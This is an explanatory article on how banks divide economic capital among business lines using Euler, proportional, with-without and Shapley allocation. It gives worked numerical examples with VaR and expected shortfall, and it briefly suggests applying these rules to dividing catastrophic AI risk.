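# Euler and Marginal-Contribution Capital Allocation in Banking, and Whether It Could Divide Catastrophic AI Risk

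## Why do the risks of a bank's business lines not add up?

A bank's business lines, such as corporate lending and trading, rarely have their worst years together, so the bank as a whole usually needs less capital than its lines would need as separate companies. Capital is the owners' money, which takes losses before depositors and other creditors do. Capital allocation divides the bank's total capital requirement among the lines, which means deciding how they share the saving. *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) reports something close to agreement in the literature on one rule, Euler allocation, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler. The rule charges each line according to how fast total risk would rise if that line grew slightly. A government that capped the total risk of catastrophe from advanced AI would also have to divide a total among sources that might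 or might not fail together.

### From possible losses to one number

A bank does not know what a line will lose next year, but it can estimate how likely each size of loss is. Those sizes and their probabilities make up the line's loss distribution. A small lending line might have this one:

| Loss over the year | Probability | Probability of a loss this size or smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
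| 50 | 6% | 96% |
| 200 | 3% | 99% |
| 500 | 1% | 100% |

The average, or expected, loss is 14. The bank treats it as a cost of doing business and recovers it through the interest rates it charges. Economic capital covers losses beyond that. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009), a review of large banks' methods by the international body of bank supervisors, defines it as the amount a bank needs to absorb unexpected losses over a given period at a given confidence level. At 99%, the line in the table needs 200 − 14 = 186. Real confidence levels are higher, because banks choose them to match the credit rating they want. In a 2007 industry survey that the Committee cites, banks equated an AA rating with a default probability of 0.02% to 0.07%, which means a confidence level of 99.93% to 99.98%. Economic capital is a calculated need, and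 the capital a bank actually holds may be quite different.

A risk measure turns a loss distribution into one number. The figure of 200 above is the line's Value-at-Risk (VaR) at 99%, the smallest loss that the line has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. Formally, VaR at level p is the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p, where L is the loss written as a positive number. At 95% the line's VaR is 50, because the probability of a loss of 50 or less is 96% and the probability of no loss is only 90%. VaR depends on only one point of the distribution, so the VaRs at 95% and 99% would be the same if the worst loss were 5,000 instead of 500.

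Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the cases beyond the chosen point. The line's worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% that lose 500, the 3% that lose 200, and another 1% taken from the cases that lose 50. ES is therefore (0.01 × 500 + 0.03 × 200 + 0.01 × 50) / 0.05 = 230. If the worst loss were 5,000 instead of 500, ES would be 1,130.

### Three lines and a total of 141.4

Suppose a bank has three business lines whose losses next year follow normal distributions (bell curves). The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is $100 million for line 1, $60 million for line 2 and $40 million for line 3. Correlation measures how closely two losses move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.5 for lines 1 and 2, so a bad year for one tends to be a bad year for the other. It is 0 for lines 1 and 3. It is −0.25 for lines 2 and 3, so line 3 tends to do a little better when line 2 does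 worse.

Take the standard deviation as the risk measure. The stand-alone risks, meaning the risk of each line taken by itself, sum to 100 + 60 + 40 = 200. For the bank as a whole, it is the squares of the standard deviations (the variances) that add, together with a term for each pair of lines:

100² + 60² + 40² + 2(0.5 × 100 × 60) + 2(0 × 100 × 40) + 2(−0.25 × 60 × 40)

= 10,000 + 3,600 + 1,600 + 6,000 + 0 − 1,200 = 20,000

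The total risk is the square root of 20,000, or 141.4. This is 58.6 less than 200, the sum of the stand-alone risks, and the difference, about 29% of that sum, is the diversification benefit. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) expresses the same relationship as a diversification index, the total risk divided by the sum of the stand-alone risks, which here is 0.71.

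The benefit does not depend on line 3 tending to offset line 2. If all three correlations were zero, the total would be even lower, at 123.3, because unrelated lines seldom have bad years at the same time. The total would be 200 only if every pair had a correlation of 1, so adding up the stand-alone figures amounts to assuming that all the lines do badly together.

When losses are normally distributed, the choice of risk measure does not change the percentage diversification benefit. VaR at 99.9% is then 3.09 standard deviations above the expected loss, and ES over the worst 2.5% of cases is 2.34 standard deviations above it. Measured by VaR, the three lines' risks are 309, 185 and 124, which add up to 618, while the bank's is 437. Each figure is 3.09 times the standard deviation, so the benefit is still 29% and the calculations can keep using standard deviations.

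Real banks do much the same calculation, though mostly across types of risk (credit, market, operational) rather than across business lines. In the 2007 survey, more than 60% of banks combined their risks with a matrix of correlations, as above, and banks estimated the diversification benefit at 10% to 30%. Two academic estimates that the Basel Committee mentions are further apart, one at 10% to 12% and the other above 40%. The correlations are the weak point, because where a bank lacked data it relied on expert judgment, often rounding up to the nearest multiple of 25 percentage points. Many supervisors doubted the resulting benefit enough to disregard it for their own purposes. Deutsche Bank still uses this structure. Its *Pillar 3 Report* for the end of 2025, a public disclosure of its risks, describes separate economic capital models for credit, market, operational and strategic risk,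 and then the diversification between them.

### Can the total exceed the sum?

In the three-line bank it cannot. In general the answer depends on the risk measure, and the standard way to sort risk measures comes from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They proposed four properties and called any measure that has them all coherent. With losses as positive numbers, and ρ for the risk measure, the properties are these:

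- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every scenario, its risk is at least as high.
- Positive homogeneity: if every exposure doubles, the risk doubles. In symbols, ρ(aL) = aρ(L) for any positive a. Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree 1.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of 10 raises the risk by exactly 10.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂), so the total never exceeds the sum of the parts.

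Standard deviation is not coherent because it violates monotonicity. A position that will gain either nothing or 100 never does worse than one that is certain to break even, yet its standard deviation is positive and the other's is 0. This does not affect the three-line example, which uses standard deviation only as a stand-in for VaR or ES measured from the expected loss.

VaR has the first three properties and lacks the fourth. Take two loans of 100 each. Each defaults with a probability of 4%, independently of the other, and a default loses the whole amount. At 95%, each loan alone has a VaR of 0, since it loses nothing with a probability of 96%. Now put both in one portfolio:

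| Outcome | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loan defaults | 92.16% | 0 |
| One loan defaults | 7.68% | 100 |
| Both loans default | 0.16% | 200 |

The probability of losing nothing on the pair is below 95%, so the pair's VaR is 100. A bank that put each loan in its own business line would therefore report a VaR of 0 for each line and 100 for the whole bank. It would also have a perverse reason to prefer one loan of 200 (VaR 0) to two independent loans of 100 (VaR 100).

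Expected shortfall (ES) gives a sensible result for the same loans. The worst 5% of cases for one loan contain 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss, an average of 80. For the pair, they contain 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, an average of 103.2, which is less than the 160 for the two loans added separately. Some texts instead define ES as the average of all losses at or above VaR. That gives 4 for each loan alone and 102 for the pair, so subadditivity fails again. This happens because a single outcome in a lumpy distribution can straddle the 95% mark. Averaging exactly the worst 5% of cases, splitting an outcome where necessary, avoids the problem.

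Experts disagree about how much VaR's failures of subadditivity matter in practice. VaR is subadditive when losses follow a normal distribution or, more generally, an elliptical one, and the Basel Committee reported that many practitioners regard the exceptions as mainly academic. Holden agrees, because most practitioners report a diversification benefit of around 30%. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a bank that combines its risks through a correlation matrix always gets a total no greater than their sum, whether or not VaR is subadditive for its losses. The Committee thought the problem was more of a concern for credit and operational risk, where losses are rare and large, than for market risk.

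Subadditivity has also been criticised as too strict a requirement. It is usually explained with a phrase from Artzner et al., "a merger does not create extra risk". Rau-Bredow (2019) argues in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* that bank mergers can create extra risk, for instance by leaving the deposit insurer with larger payouts. His objection is strongest for separate companies. Business lines inside one bank already share a single pool of capital, so a profit in trading helps to pay for a loss in lending, and subadditivity is a reasonable requirement for the bank's internal risk measure. Regulators have also moved towards subadditivity. The Basel Committee's 2016 rules for market risk replaced VaR with expected shortfall (ES), a change that Rau-Bredow attributes to VaR's lack of subadditivity, and the current Bank for International Settlements standard requires banks to calculate ES daily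 at the 97.5% level.

No choice of risk measure helps when losses in one line worsen losses in another. The Basel Committee gives the example of foreign-currency loans. One team measures the risk that the exchange rate moves and another measures the risk that borrowers default, each assuming that the other risk stays the same. But a fall in the borrowers' own currency increases their debts in that currency and makes them more likely to default, so the true risk can exceed the two measurements combined. Subadditivity doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to losses that the bank has measured correctly, and the separate measurements here leave out part of the loss.

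### Why a bank wants the total divided

The bank's board can use the total of 141.4 to see how much capital the whole business needs, but that total is of little use to a manager pricing a loan. The lowest interest rate a bank can sensibly accept covers its cost of funds, the expected loss, and a return to the owners on the capital the loan ties up. Suppose funds cost 3%, the expected loss is 0.5%, and the owners want an extra 10% on capital. If the bank allots 8 of capital to a loan of 100, the lowest rate is 4.3%. If it allots 4, the lowest rate is 3.9%, and the bank may win a customer it would have lost at 4.3%.

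Allocation also changes how lines compare. Banks divide a line's profit by its allocated capital to get a risk-adjusted return. A profit of 5 on line 3 is a return of 12.5% on its stand-alone capital of 40, but 50% if the bank's rule allocates it 10. The shares also serve as limits, since each line has to keep its risk within its allocated capital. They help a bank find concentrations too, because a loan that looks safe by itself may add a lot of risk to the portfolio, while a risky one may add little if the portfolio is exposed to quite different things. Allocation doesn't move any money. Dhaene, Tsanakas and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Capital Allocation Principles*, call it notional because the firm's assets and liabilities stay pooled, and they note that there are countless ways to do it.

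The simplest method is to shrink every stand-alone figure by the same 29%, which gives shares of 70.7, 42.4 and 28.3 that add up to the required 141.4. Dhaene and colleagues describe the VaR version of this method, the haircut allocation, and point out its weakness, which is that the relative sizes of the shares don't depend on how the losses move together.

A second bank shows the weakness. Its lines also have standard deviations of 100, 60 and 40, but lines 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.6 and the other pairs are uncorrelated. The variance is 15,200 + 2(0.6 × 100 × 40) = 20,000, so the total is again 141.4. In the first bank, line 3 is uncorrelated with line 1 and tends to offset the losses of line 2. In the second, it tends to lose money when line 1 does. The haircut charges line 3 the same 28.3 in both, whereas Euler allocation charges it about 7 in the first and 28 in the second. The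 stand-alone figures and the total are identical in the two banks, so they are not enough to determine how much of the 141.4 each line should bear.

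## How does Euler allocation divide the total?

Line 3's charge differs between the two banks because the total rises quickly as a line grows if that line tends to lose money along with the rest of the bank, and rises slowly or even falls if the line's losses come at other times.

To make this exact, give every line an exposure weight uᵢ, which is 1 at the line's present size. A weight of 1.01 makes the line 1% larger and its loss 1% larger in every scenario. The bank's loss is then

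L(u) = u₁L₁ + u₂L₂ + … + uₙLₙ

and its total risk ρ(L(u)) is a function of the weights. Call that function f(u). In the three-line bank, with standard deviation as the risk measure, f(1, 1, 1) = 141.4.

Growing line 1 by 1% raises this total by 0.920. The same growth in line 2 raises it by 0.425, and in line 3 by 0.071. Multiplying by 100 gives rates of 92.0, 42.5 and 7.1 per unit of weight. As the steps shrink, the rates approach 91.9, 42.4 and 7.1, which are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂uᵢ at the present weights. Each derivative is that line's Euler contribution, the amount of capital the bank allocates to it. The three contributions sum to 141.4.

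Holden credits the idea to Litterman's *Hot Spots and Hedges* (1996), a paper on finding the positions that account for most of a portfolio's risk. Tasche gave the main economic argument for it in a 1999 working paper, *Risk Contributions and Performance Measurement*.

### Why the shares add up

If every line grows by 1%, the whole bank grows by 1%, and its risk rises by 1%, or 1.414. The three separate increases above add up to 1.416. The gap disappears as the growth step shrinks, so the rates must add up to the total.

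The proof takes a few lines. In terms of the weights, homogeneity of degree 1 means that, for any positive h,

f(hu) = h f(u)

Differentiate both sides with respect to h. The right side gives f(u). On the left, h multiplies every weight, so the chain rule gives one term for each line:

u₁ ∂f/∂u₁(hu) + u₂ ∂f/∂u₂(hu) + … + uₙ ∂f/∂uₙ(hu) = f(u)

When h = 1 and every weight is 1, its value at the present size, the derivatives sum to the total. This is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, which gives the rule its name and its full allocation property.

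Tasche points out that the converse also holds, so the derivatives of a smooth risk measure add up to the total at every size only if the measure is homogeneous of degree 1. Variance is homogeneous of degree 2, because doubling every exposure quadruples it. In the three-line bank, its derivatives are 26,000, 12,000 and 2,000, which sum to 40,000, twice the variance of 20,000. Its square root, the standard deviation, is homogeneous of degree 1, which is one reason to use it instead.

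### The formulas for standard deviation, VaR and ES

For standard deviation, f(u) is the square root of a sum of covariances. The covariance of two losses is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the covariance of a loss with itself is its variance. Differentiating gives

share of line i = cov(Lᵢ, L) / σ(L)

where σ(L) is the standard deviation of the bank's total loss. The calculation for the three lines, with each sum running over lines 1, 2 and 3 in order, is:

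| Line | Covariance with the bank's total loss | Divided by 141.4 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 + 3,000 + 0 = 13,000 | 91.9 | 65% |
| 2 | 3,000 + 3,600 − 600 = 6,000 | 42.4 | 30% |
| 3 | 0 − 600 + 1,600 = 1,000 | 7.1 | 5% |
| Bank | 20,000 | 141.4 | 100% |

A line's share also equals its stand-alone risk multiplied by its correlation with the whole bank. These correlations are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.18. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, no line's share exceeds its stand-alone risk, and Tasche shows that this limit holds for every smooth risk measure that is subadditive and homogeneous of degree 1. A share can be negative. If line 3 were a quarter of its present size, with a standard deviation of 10, its tendency to offset line 2 would outweigh its own risk, and its share would be −0.4.

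Compared with the haircut, Euler allocation moves about 21 units of capital from line 3 to line 1. Line 2 gets 42.4 under both methods only because its correlation with the bank happens to equal the ratio of the bank's total risk to the sum of the lines' stand-alone risks.

For VaR, the share is an average over particular scenarios:

share of line i = E[Lᵢ | L = VaR(L)]

The bar means "given that", so the formula averages line i's loss over all the scenarios in which the bank as a whole loses exactly its VaR. Tasche (2000), in *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative*, derives the formula from the definition of VaR. At 99.9%, VaR is a boundary with 99.9% of the probability at or below it. If line i grows slightly, the bank's loss in each scenario shifts by a small multiple of line i's loss. Scenarios far from the boundary stay on the same side, so they don't affect VaR. To keep 99.9%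 of the probability at or below the boundary, the boundary has to move by the average shift of the scenarios on it, which is proportional to line i's average loss in them. The lines' averages add up to VaR because their losses add up to VaR in each scenario on the boundary.

For ES, the average runs over the whole tail:

share of line i = E[Lᵢ | L ≥ VaR(L)]

Tasche gives both formulas in terms of profit and loss, and subtracts from each loan's share the interest it would earn if the borrower repaid. Only losses count here, so that term drops out.

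### Why normal losses give the same percentages

At 99.9%, the VaR of the three-line bank is 437.0, measured from the expected loss, and the lines' shares are 284.1, 131.1 and 21.9. ES over the worst 2.5% of cases is 330.6, and the shares are 214.9, 99.2 and 16.5. Both measures divide the total 65%, 30% and 5%, as standard deviation does.

This happens because normal losses have an unusually simple relation between the parts and the whole. If the bank's total loss is s, line i's average loss is

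E[Lᵢ | L = s] = E[Lᵢ] + (cov(Lᵢ, L) / var(L)) × (s − E[L])

which is a straight line in s. For line 1 the slope is 13,000/20,000, or 65%. Whether the bank loses 100 or 1,000 more than expected, line 1 accounts on average for 65% of the excess. VaR uses this straight line at one point, ES averages over part of it, and the standard-deviation share has the same ratio of covariance to variance. So the choice of risk measure changes the amount of capital but not the way the bank divides it.

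Some banks' losses are far from normally distributed, and line i's average loss can then be a nonlinear function of s. A line with rare, very large losses may account for little of a total loss of 100 but nearly all of a total loss of 1,000. *A Laplace-based perspective on conditional mean risk sharing* (Blier-Wong, 2026) gives each source's proportion explicitly as a function of the total. The paper is about insurance pools that divide actual losses, where each member pays its average loss given the pool's total, but the formula is the same as the one for the VaR share.

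An example from Holden takes the effect to an extreme. Source A loses 200 with a probability of 0.75% and otherwise nothing. Source B, independently, loses 100 with a probability of 0.75% and otherwise nothing. Source A is plainly the riskier of the two. The VaR row at 99% is Holden's, and the formulas above give the other two:

| Risk measure | Total | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
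| Standard deviation | 19.3 | 15.4 (80%) | 3.9 (20%) |
| VaR at 99% | 100 | 0 (0%) | 100 (100%) |
| ES at 99% | 175.6 | 150 (85%) | 25.6 (15%) |

The probability that neither source fails is 98.5%, and the probability that the total is at most 100 is 99.25%, so VaR is 100. The bank loses exactly 100 only when B fails alone, so B bears the whole charge, although B's VaR by itself is 0. B could even escape the charge by becoming riskier, because if its loss rose from 100 to 250, VaR would be 200 and A would bear all of it. Holden thinks this defect may matter more than VaR's lack of subadditivity when a company asks whether its allocation is fair. The ES row, which uses exactly the worst 1% of cases, divides the total in a way most people would find sensible.

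*Capital allocation and tail central moments for the multivariate normal mean-variance mixture* (Calderín-Ojeda, Chen and Tan, 2026) criticizes ES for depending only on average losses in the tail. Two lines that each lose 50 on average in the bank's worst cases receive the same ES share, even if one always loses 50 in those cases and the other loses either nothing or 500. The paper adds charges based on how each line's losses vary with the bank's within the tail. When applied to stock-market losses, these charges pick up patterns that ES shares miss. The basic version of the paper's tail measure isn't homogeneous of degree 1, so, as with variance, it needs a root taken before Euler's theorem applies.

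A bank could also use the straight line as an approximation when losses are not normal. Tasche notes that shares calculated this way still add up to VaR. However, they no longer have the link with profitability described below.

### A line's charge can change when the line does not

Suppose that the correlation between lines 1 and 3 rises from 0 to 0.5, perhaps because both now lend to the same industry. Nothing else changes. The total rises to 154.9, and the shares move as follows:

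| Line | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9 | 96.8 | +4.9 |
| 2 | 42.4 | 38.7 | −3.7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 19.4 | +12.3 |
| Bank | 141.4 | 154.9 | +13.5 |

Line 2's charge falls by 3.7, though its loans and its correlations with the other lines haven't changed. Its covariance with the bank's total loss is still 6,000, but the formula now divides that by 154.9 instead of 141.4. The bank's bad years now depend more on lines 1 and 3 doing badly together, so line 2's losses coincide with those years a little less often, and its correlation with the whole bank drops from 0.71 to 0.65.

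Line 2's charge measures what the line adds to this particular bank, so changes in the other lines can move it. A manager who saw only the charge might mistakenly conclude that line 2 had become safer.

This doesn't happen in the model that the Basel II rules of the 2000s used to set capital for loans. In that model, a single factor, roughly the state of the economy, drives all the losses in a large loan book. Tasche (2006), in *Measuring sectoral diversification in an asymptotic multi-factor framework*, shows that the VaR and ES shares then equal the stand-alone risks. A loan's charge depends only on the loan itself, so a bank can calculate its total by adding up the charges loan by loan. But the model has no diversification benefit to divide, because all the loans do badly at once.

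### The link with return on risk capital

Euler shares are distinctive because a bank can use them as a guide to where to grow. Adding up to the total is not a strong argument for a rule, since the haircut's shares also add up.

The risk-adjusted return that banks calculate for each line is also known as return on risk capital, or RORAC. The bank as a whole has one too, its expected profit divided by its total risk. Suppose that the three lines expect profits of 8, 5 and 2:

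| Line | Expected profit | Return on the Euler share | Return on the haircut share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 28.3% | 7.1% |
| Bank | 15 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Under the haircut, line 1 has a higher return than the bank as a whole and line 3 has a lower one. The Euler shares reverse this, and they correctly show which line the bank should expand. If line 1 and its profit both grow by 10%, the bank's return falls from 10.61% to 10.49%. The same growth in line 3 raises the bank's return to 10.69%, so a bank that relied on the haircut would be wrong to favor line 1.

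Line i has expected profit mᵢ, and the bank has expected profit M. When line i grows slightly, the bank gains profit at the rate mᵢ and risk at the rate ∂f/∂uᵢ. If the line's Euler share is positive, a small expansion therefore raises the bank's return M/f exactly when the line's return on that share, mᵢ / (∂f/∂uᵢ), is greater than M/f.

No other set of shares always gives the right signal about whether to grow a line. If a rule gives line i a share other than ∂f/∂uᵢ, then for some profit the line's return is above the bank's under one share and below it under the other. For example, the haircut gives line 3 a share of 28.3 instead of 7.1, so if the bank earns 10% overall, the haircut gives the wrong signal whenever line 3's profit is between 0.7 and 2.8. Tasche calls shares that always give the right signal RORAC compatible, and his 1999 theorem states that only the Euler shares qualify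 when the risk measure is smooth. *Suitability of Capital Allocations for Performance Measurement* (Kromer and Overbeck, 2013) restates the theorem to cover shrinking a line as well. In this form, if growing a line slightly would raise the bank's return, shrinking it slightly must lower the return.

"Always" in this theorem means the advice must be right for every possible set of expected profits, including ones the bank will never see. For one particular set of profits, many other shares would also give the right advice, as the haircut did for line 2 above.

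The axioms proposed by Denault and by Kalkbrener lead to the same rule, as do several other arguments. The argument from returns is the most practical because it describes a decision that banks make. A bank that follows it will keep moving exposure towards lines with above-average returns, and at the best mix, all the lines earn the same return on their allocated capital. For a credit portfolio with two parts, Tasche finds that the best mix gives one of them a weight of about 70%.

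The best mix depends on the risk measure. In another of Holden's examples, two assets have the same expected profit, but one has a much higher chance of extremely large losses. The best mix puts about 30% in the safer asset when risk is measured by VaR, and about 70% when it is measured by ES. This is because the other asset is dangerous mainly in the losses beyond VaR, which only ES includes.

Holden then measures the bank's total by VaR and divides it in proportion to ES shares, as a bank might if its regulator required VaR but it preferred the better-behaved ES. With this division, the two assets earn very different returns on their shares at the mix that maximises the bank's return, and a bank that shifted money until the two returns were roughly equal would end up far from that mix. Holden concludes that a bank should calculate and divide its total with the same measure.

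### What the mathematics assumes

The results above depend on the following assumptions, and for a real bank they hold only approximately.

Euler allocation requires the bank's loss to be the sum of its lines' losses, and a line that is 10% bigger to lose 10% more in every scenario. Tasche acknowledges that the argument for Euler shares relies heavily on this linearity. It holds less well for the foreign-currency loans in which a falling exchange rate causes defaults, and it fails for catastrophes that overlap or that need two sources to fail together.

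The risk measure must be homogeneous of degree 1. Standard deviation, VaR and ES all are, so in practice the harder requirement is that losses grow in proportion to the size of the position. Tasche's 2006 paper calls this assumption natural as long as the position is small compared with its market and the bank can sell it without trouble. A bank that owns a tenth of all the bonds a company has issued would push the price down by selling, so doubling its holding would more than double its loss.

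Euler allocation also requires the risk measure to be smooth enough to have a derivative. Tasche's 2000 paper lists conditions under which VaR and ES do. Normal losses meet these conditions, provided that no line's loss is an exact combination of the others'. The conditions also hold when one line has a continuous loss distribution and is independent of the rest, as long as the others have finite average losses. Lumpy losses may not meet them.

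Suppose both of Holden's sources lose 100, so that they are identical. ES at 99% is now 100.6. If A grows slightly, the scenarios in which A fails become worse than those in which B fails and fill up the tail, and ES rises at a rate of 75. If A shrinks slightly, B's failures fill the tail instead, and ES falls at a rate of only 25.6. The derivative therefore doesn't exist, and Euler's formula gives no single answer. Kromer and Overbeck prove, using a slightly modified definition of the right advice, that suitable shares still exist in such cases for a wide class of risk measures that includes ES, but the shares are no longer unique. Here A's share could be anything from 25.6 to 75, with B taking the rest. An equal split is possible, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it.

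The bank must also know the joint distribution, which is hard to estimate, and that distribution must stay fixed while the weights change. Growing a lending line by 1% therefore has to mean adding 1% more of the same loans, but a bank that wants to grow a line quickly may have to accept weaker borrowers. The rest of the portfolio also changes over time. Holden considers a portfolio of two investments, each lasting two years, with one coming up for renewal every year. One possible new investment returns 4.4% on its share when combined with the investment the bank already holds. But the older investment expires after a year, and its replacement may diversify the portfolio better. Averaged over the two years, the new investment's expected return is 5.1%, so today's shares make it look worse than it is.

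Finally, the changes must be small, because an Euler share is a rate at the present size, and the rate moves as the line grows. If line 3's rate stayed at its share of 7.1, doubling the line would add 7.1 to the total. Doubling actually adds 12.2, and by then the rate is 16.9. With the profits in the table above, doubling line 3 would raise the bank's return from 10.6% to 11.1%, but growing it fourfold would reduce the return to 10.4%, even though line 3 started with by far the highest return. Coleman and Litterman (2012), in *Quantitative Risk Management*, distinguish the effect of an infinitesimal change in a position, which the Euler share measures, from the effect of removing the position altogether, which a bank needs to know when deciding whether to close a business line.

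## How do other marginal-contribution rules divide it?

The effect of removing a line altogether is its with-without contribution, the bank's total risk minus what the total would be without the line:

with-without contribution of line i = ρ(L) − ρ(L − Lᵢ)

Lines 1 and 2 together have a total risk of 140.0, so line 3 contributes 1.4, compared with an Euler share of 7.1 and a stand-alone risk of 40. The rules in use divide the three-line bank quite differently:

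| Rule | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 200.0 |
| Proportional | 70.7 | 42.4 | 28.3 | 141.4 |
| With-without | 78.2 | 33.7 | 1.4 | 113.3 |
| Shapley | 84.0 | 41.8 | 15.6 | 141.4 |
| Euler | 91.9 | 42.4 | 7.1 | 141.4 |

The proportional rule is the haircut from the first section. Its formula is

share of line i = ρ(Lᵢ) × ρ(L) / (ρ(L₁) + … + ρ(Lₙ))

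*Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025), a paper from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo that compares allocation rules, uses this rule as its benchmark because it is simple and common. The rule ignores how losses move together, and it can be undefined with VaR. For example, the two independent loans in the first section each have a VaR of 0, so the formula divides by zero.

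### Removing a whole line

Merton and Perold proposed the with-without approach for financial firms in *Theory of Risk Capital in Financial Firms* (1993). They accepted that the contributions don't add up to the total and warned that forcing them to add up could distort the apparent profitability of individual businesses.

In the three-line bank, the with-without contributions leave 28.1 of the 141.4 unallocated. Tasche proves that a line's with-without contribution never exceeds its Euler share if the risk measure is smooth, subadditive and homogeneous of degree 1. To see why, suppose the bank builds line 3 up from nothing. At first, total risk falls by 4.3 per unit of weight, because line 3 offsets line 2 and is too small to add much risk of its own. The rate rises as the line grows, and at its present size the line adds 7.1 per unit of weight. The with-without contribution is the average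 rate over this growth, 1.4, and the Euler share is the final rate, 7.1.

The with-without contribution is the right number for deciding whether to keep or close a line. Suppose line 3 has an expected profit of only 0.4, so that the bank earns 9.48% on its total risk. Line 3 earns only 5.7% on its Euler share, so shrinking it a little would raise the bank's return, to 9.49% at 90% of the line's present size. But closing the line would reduce the bank's return to 9.29%, because line 3 earns 28% on its with-without contribution of 1.4. In general, closing a line raises the bank's return only if the line earns less on its with-without contribution than the bank earns on its total risk.

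With-without therefore suits a few large activities that nobody can scale by 1%, such as a subsidiary for sale or an AI model that a company may or may not release. But each contribution assumes that all the other activities stay. Closing lines 2 and 3 together would remove 41.4 of risk, while their separate contributions sum to 35.1.

A common workaround multiplies every contribution by the same factor, here 1.25, so that they sum to 141.4. Line 1 then gets 97.6, line 2 gets 42.1 and line 3 gets 1.8. Tasche notes that the scaled figures generally lose the link with return on risk capital. They also lose their original meaning, since 97.6 is neither the effect of closing line 1 (78.2) nor the rate at which risk rises as it grows (91.9). Scaringi and Bianchetti note that the factor becomes unstable when the contributions are close to zero.

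For insurers, Myers and Read (2001) calculated marginal contributions from small changes in lines of business instead of from whole lines. They applied the Euler rule to the insurer's expected default value, roughly the average loss it would leave unpaid by defaulting.

### Averaging over every order

The with-without rule treats every line as the last to join the bank. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, for games in which players form groups, that each player should receive its average contribution over every order of joining. The three lines have six possible orders:

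| Order of joining | Line 1 adds | Line 2 adds | Line 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 100.0 | 40.0 | 1.4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 100.0 | 33.7 | 7.7 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 1.4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 78.2 | 60.0 | 3.2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 67.7 | 33.7 | 40.0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 78.2 | 23.2 | 40.0 |
| Average | 84.0 | 41.8 | 15.6 |

The additions in each row build up the whole bank, so each row sums to 141.4 and the averages do too. For n lines the formula is

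share of line i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [ρ(L_S + Lᵢ) − ρ(L_S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes line i, s is the number of lines in the group, and L_S is their combined loss. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the lines in S come before line i. These weights matter for full allocation. *Allocation of risk capital in a cost cooperative game* also considers the Banzhaf value, which gives every group the same weight and generally doesn't add up. In the three-line bank it sums to 133.8.

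Line 3's Shapley share is more than twice its Euler share because line 3 comes first in two of the six orders. In those orders its contribution is its whole stand-alone risk of 40, although the actual bank always includes the other two lines. Line 1's Shapley share is smaller than its Euler share for a similar reason. The average includes the order in which line 1 joins only line 3 and adds 67.7, although the actual bank also includes line 2, whose losses tend to accompany line 1's.

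### Fairness to groups of lines

Denault (2001), in *Coherent Allocation of Risk Capital*, asked what conditions a fair division should meet. Besides full allocation, he proposed three, which Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, restate in slightly modified form:

- No undercut: the charges of any group of lines sum to no more than the group's own risk.
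- Symmetry: if two lines add the same risk to every group that contains neither, they receive the same charge.
- Riskless allocation: a line that is certain to gain 10 receives a charge of −10.

The most important condition is no undercut, which means that no group is allocated more capital than it would need on its own. If a group is allocated more, its managers can reasonably object that belonging to the bank costs them money. Game theorists call the set of allocations that meet this condition the core.

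The proportional rule fails the test because it charges lines 2 and 3 a combined 70.7, while a bank with only those two lines would need 63.2. The Shapley shares pass for this pair, with a combined charge of 57.4, and for the other groups in this bank.

They can fail in other cases. Suppose that lines A and B each have a standard deviation of 100 and always cancel each other exactly, and that line C, also with a standard deviation of 100, is unrelated to them. The bank's total risk is 100, all of it from C. The Shapley rule assigns C only 80.5 and divides the other 19.5 between A and B, even though their combined risk is zero. Euler allocation assigns C the full 100.

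Euler allocation can violate symmetry instead. Buch and Dorfleitner prove that, for a coherent risk measure, the Euler rule satisfies symmetry in general only if the measure is linear and so recognises no diversification. Suppose risk is the expected loss plus three standard deviations. One line has an expected loss of 0 and a standard deviation of 50, and an unrelated line has an expected profit of 150 and a standard deviation of 100. Each has a stand-alone risk of 150, so in a bank with only these two lines, symmetry requires equal charges of 92.7. The Euler charges are 67.1 and 118.3, because the second line's large losses account for more of the bank's bad years. Symmetry seems less reasonable than the Euler split here, since it treats the lines as interchangeable when they are not. The conflict doesn't arise in the three-line bank, where the risk measure leaves out the expected loss.

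### Why divisible lines lead to the Euler rule

Denault reached the Euler rule by allowing groups to contain fractions of lines, such as 90% of line 1. Let kᵢ be line i's charge and w the weights of the lines in a group. No undercut then requires

w₁k₁ + … + wₙkₙ ≤ f(w)

for every choice of weights. When every weight is 1 the two sides are equal, because the charges add up to the total. The gap between the sides is therefore never negative and is zero at the present bank, which makes the present bank its minimum. At the minimum of a smooth function every derivative is zero, so kᵢ = ∂f/∂uᵢ. Weights above 1 require no separate assumption, because shrinking the whole group changes both sides in proportion. Conversely, Buch and Dorfleitner prove that the Euler shares do satisfy no undercut whenever the risk measure is subadditive.

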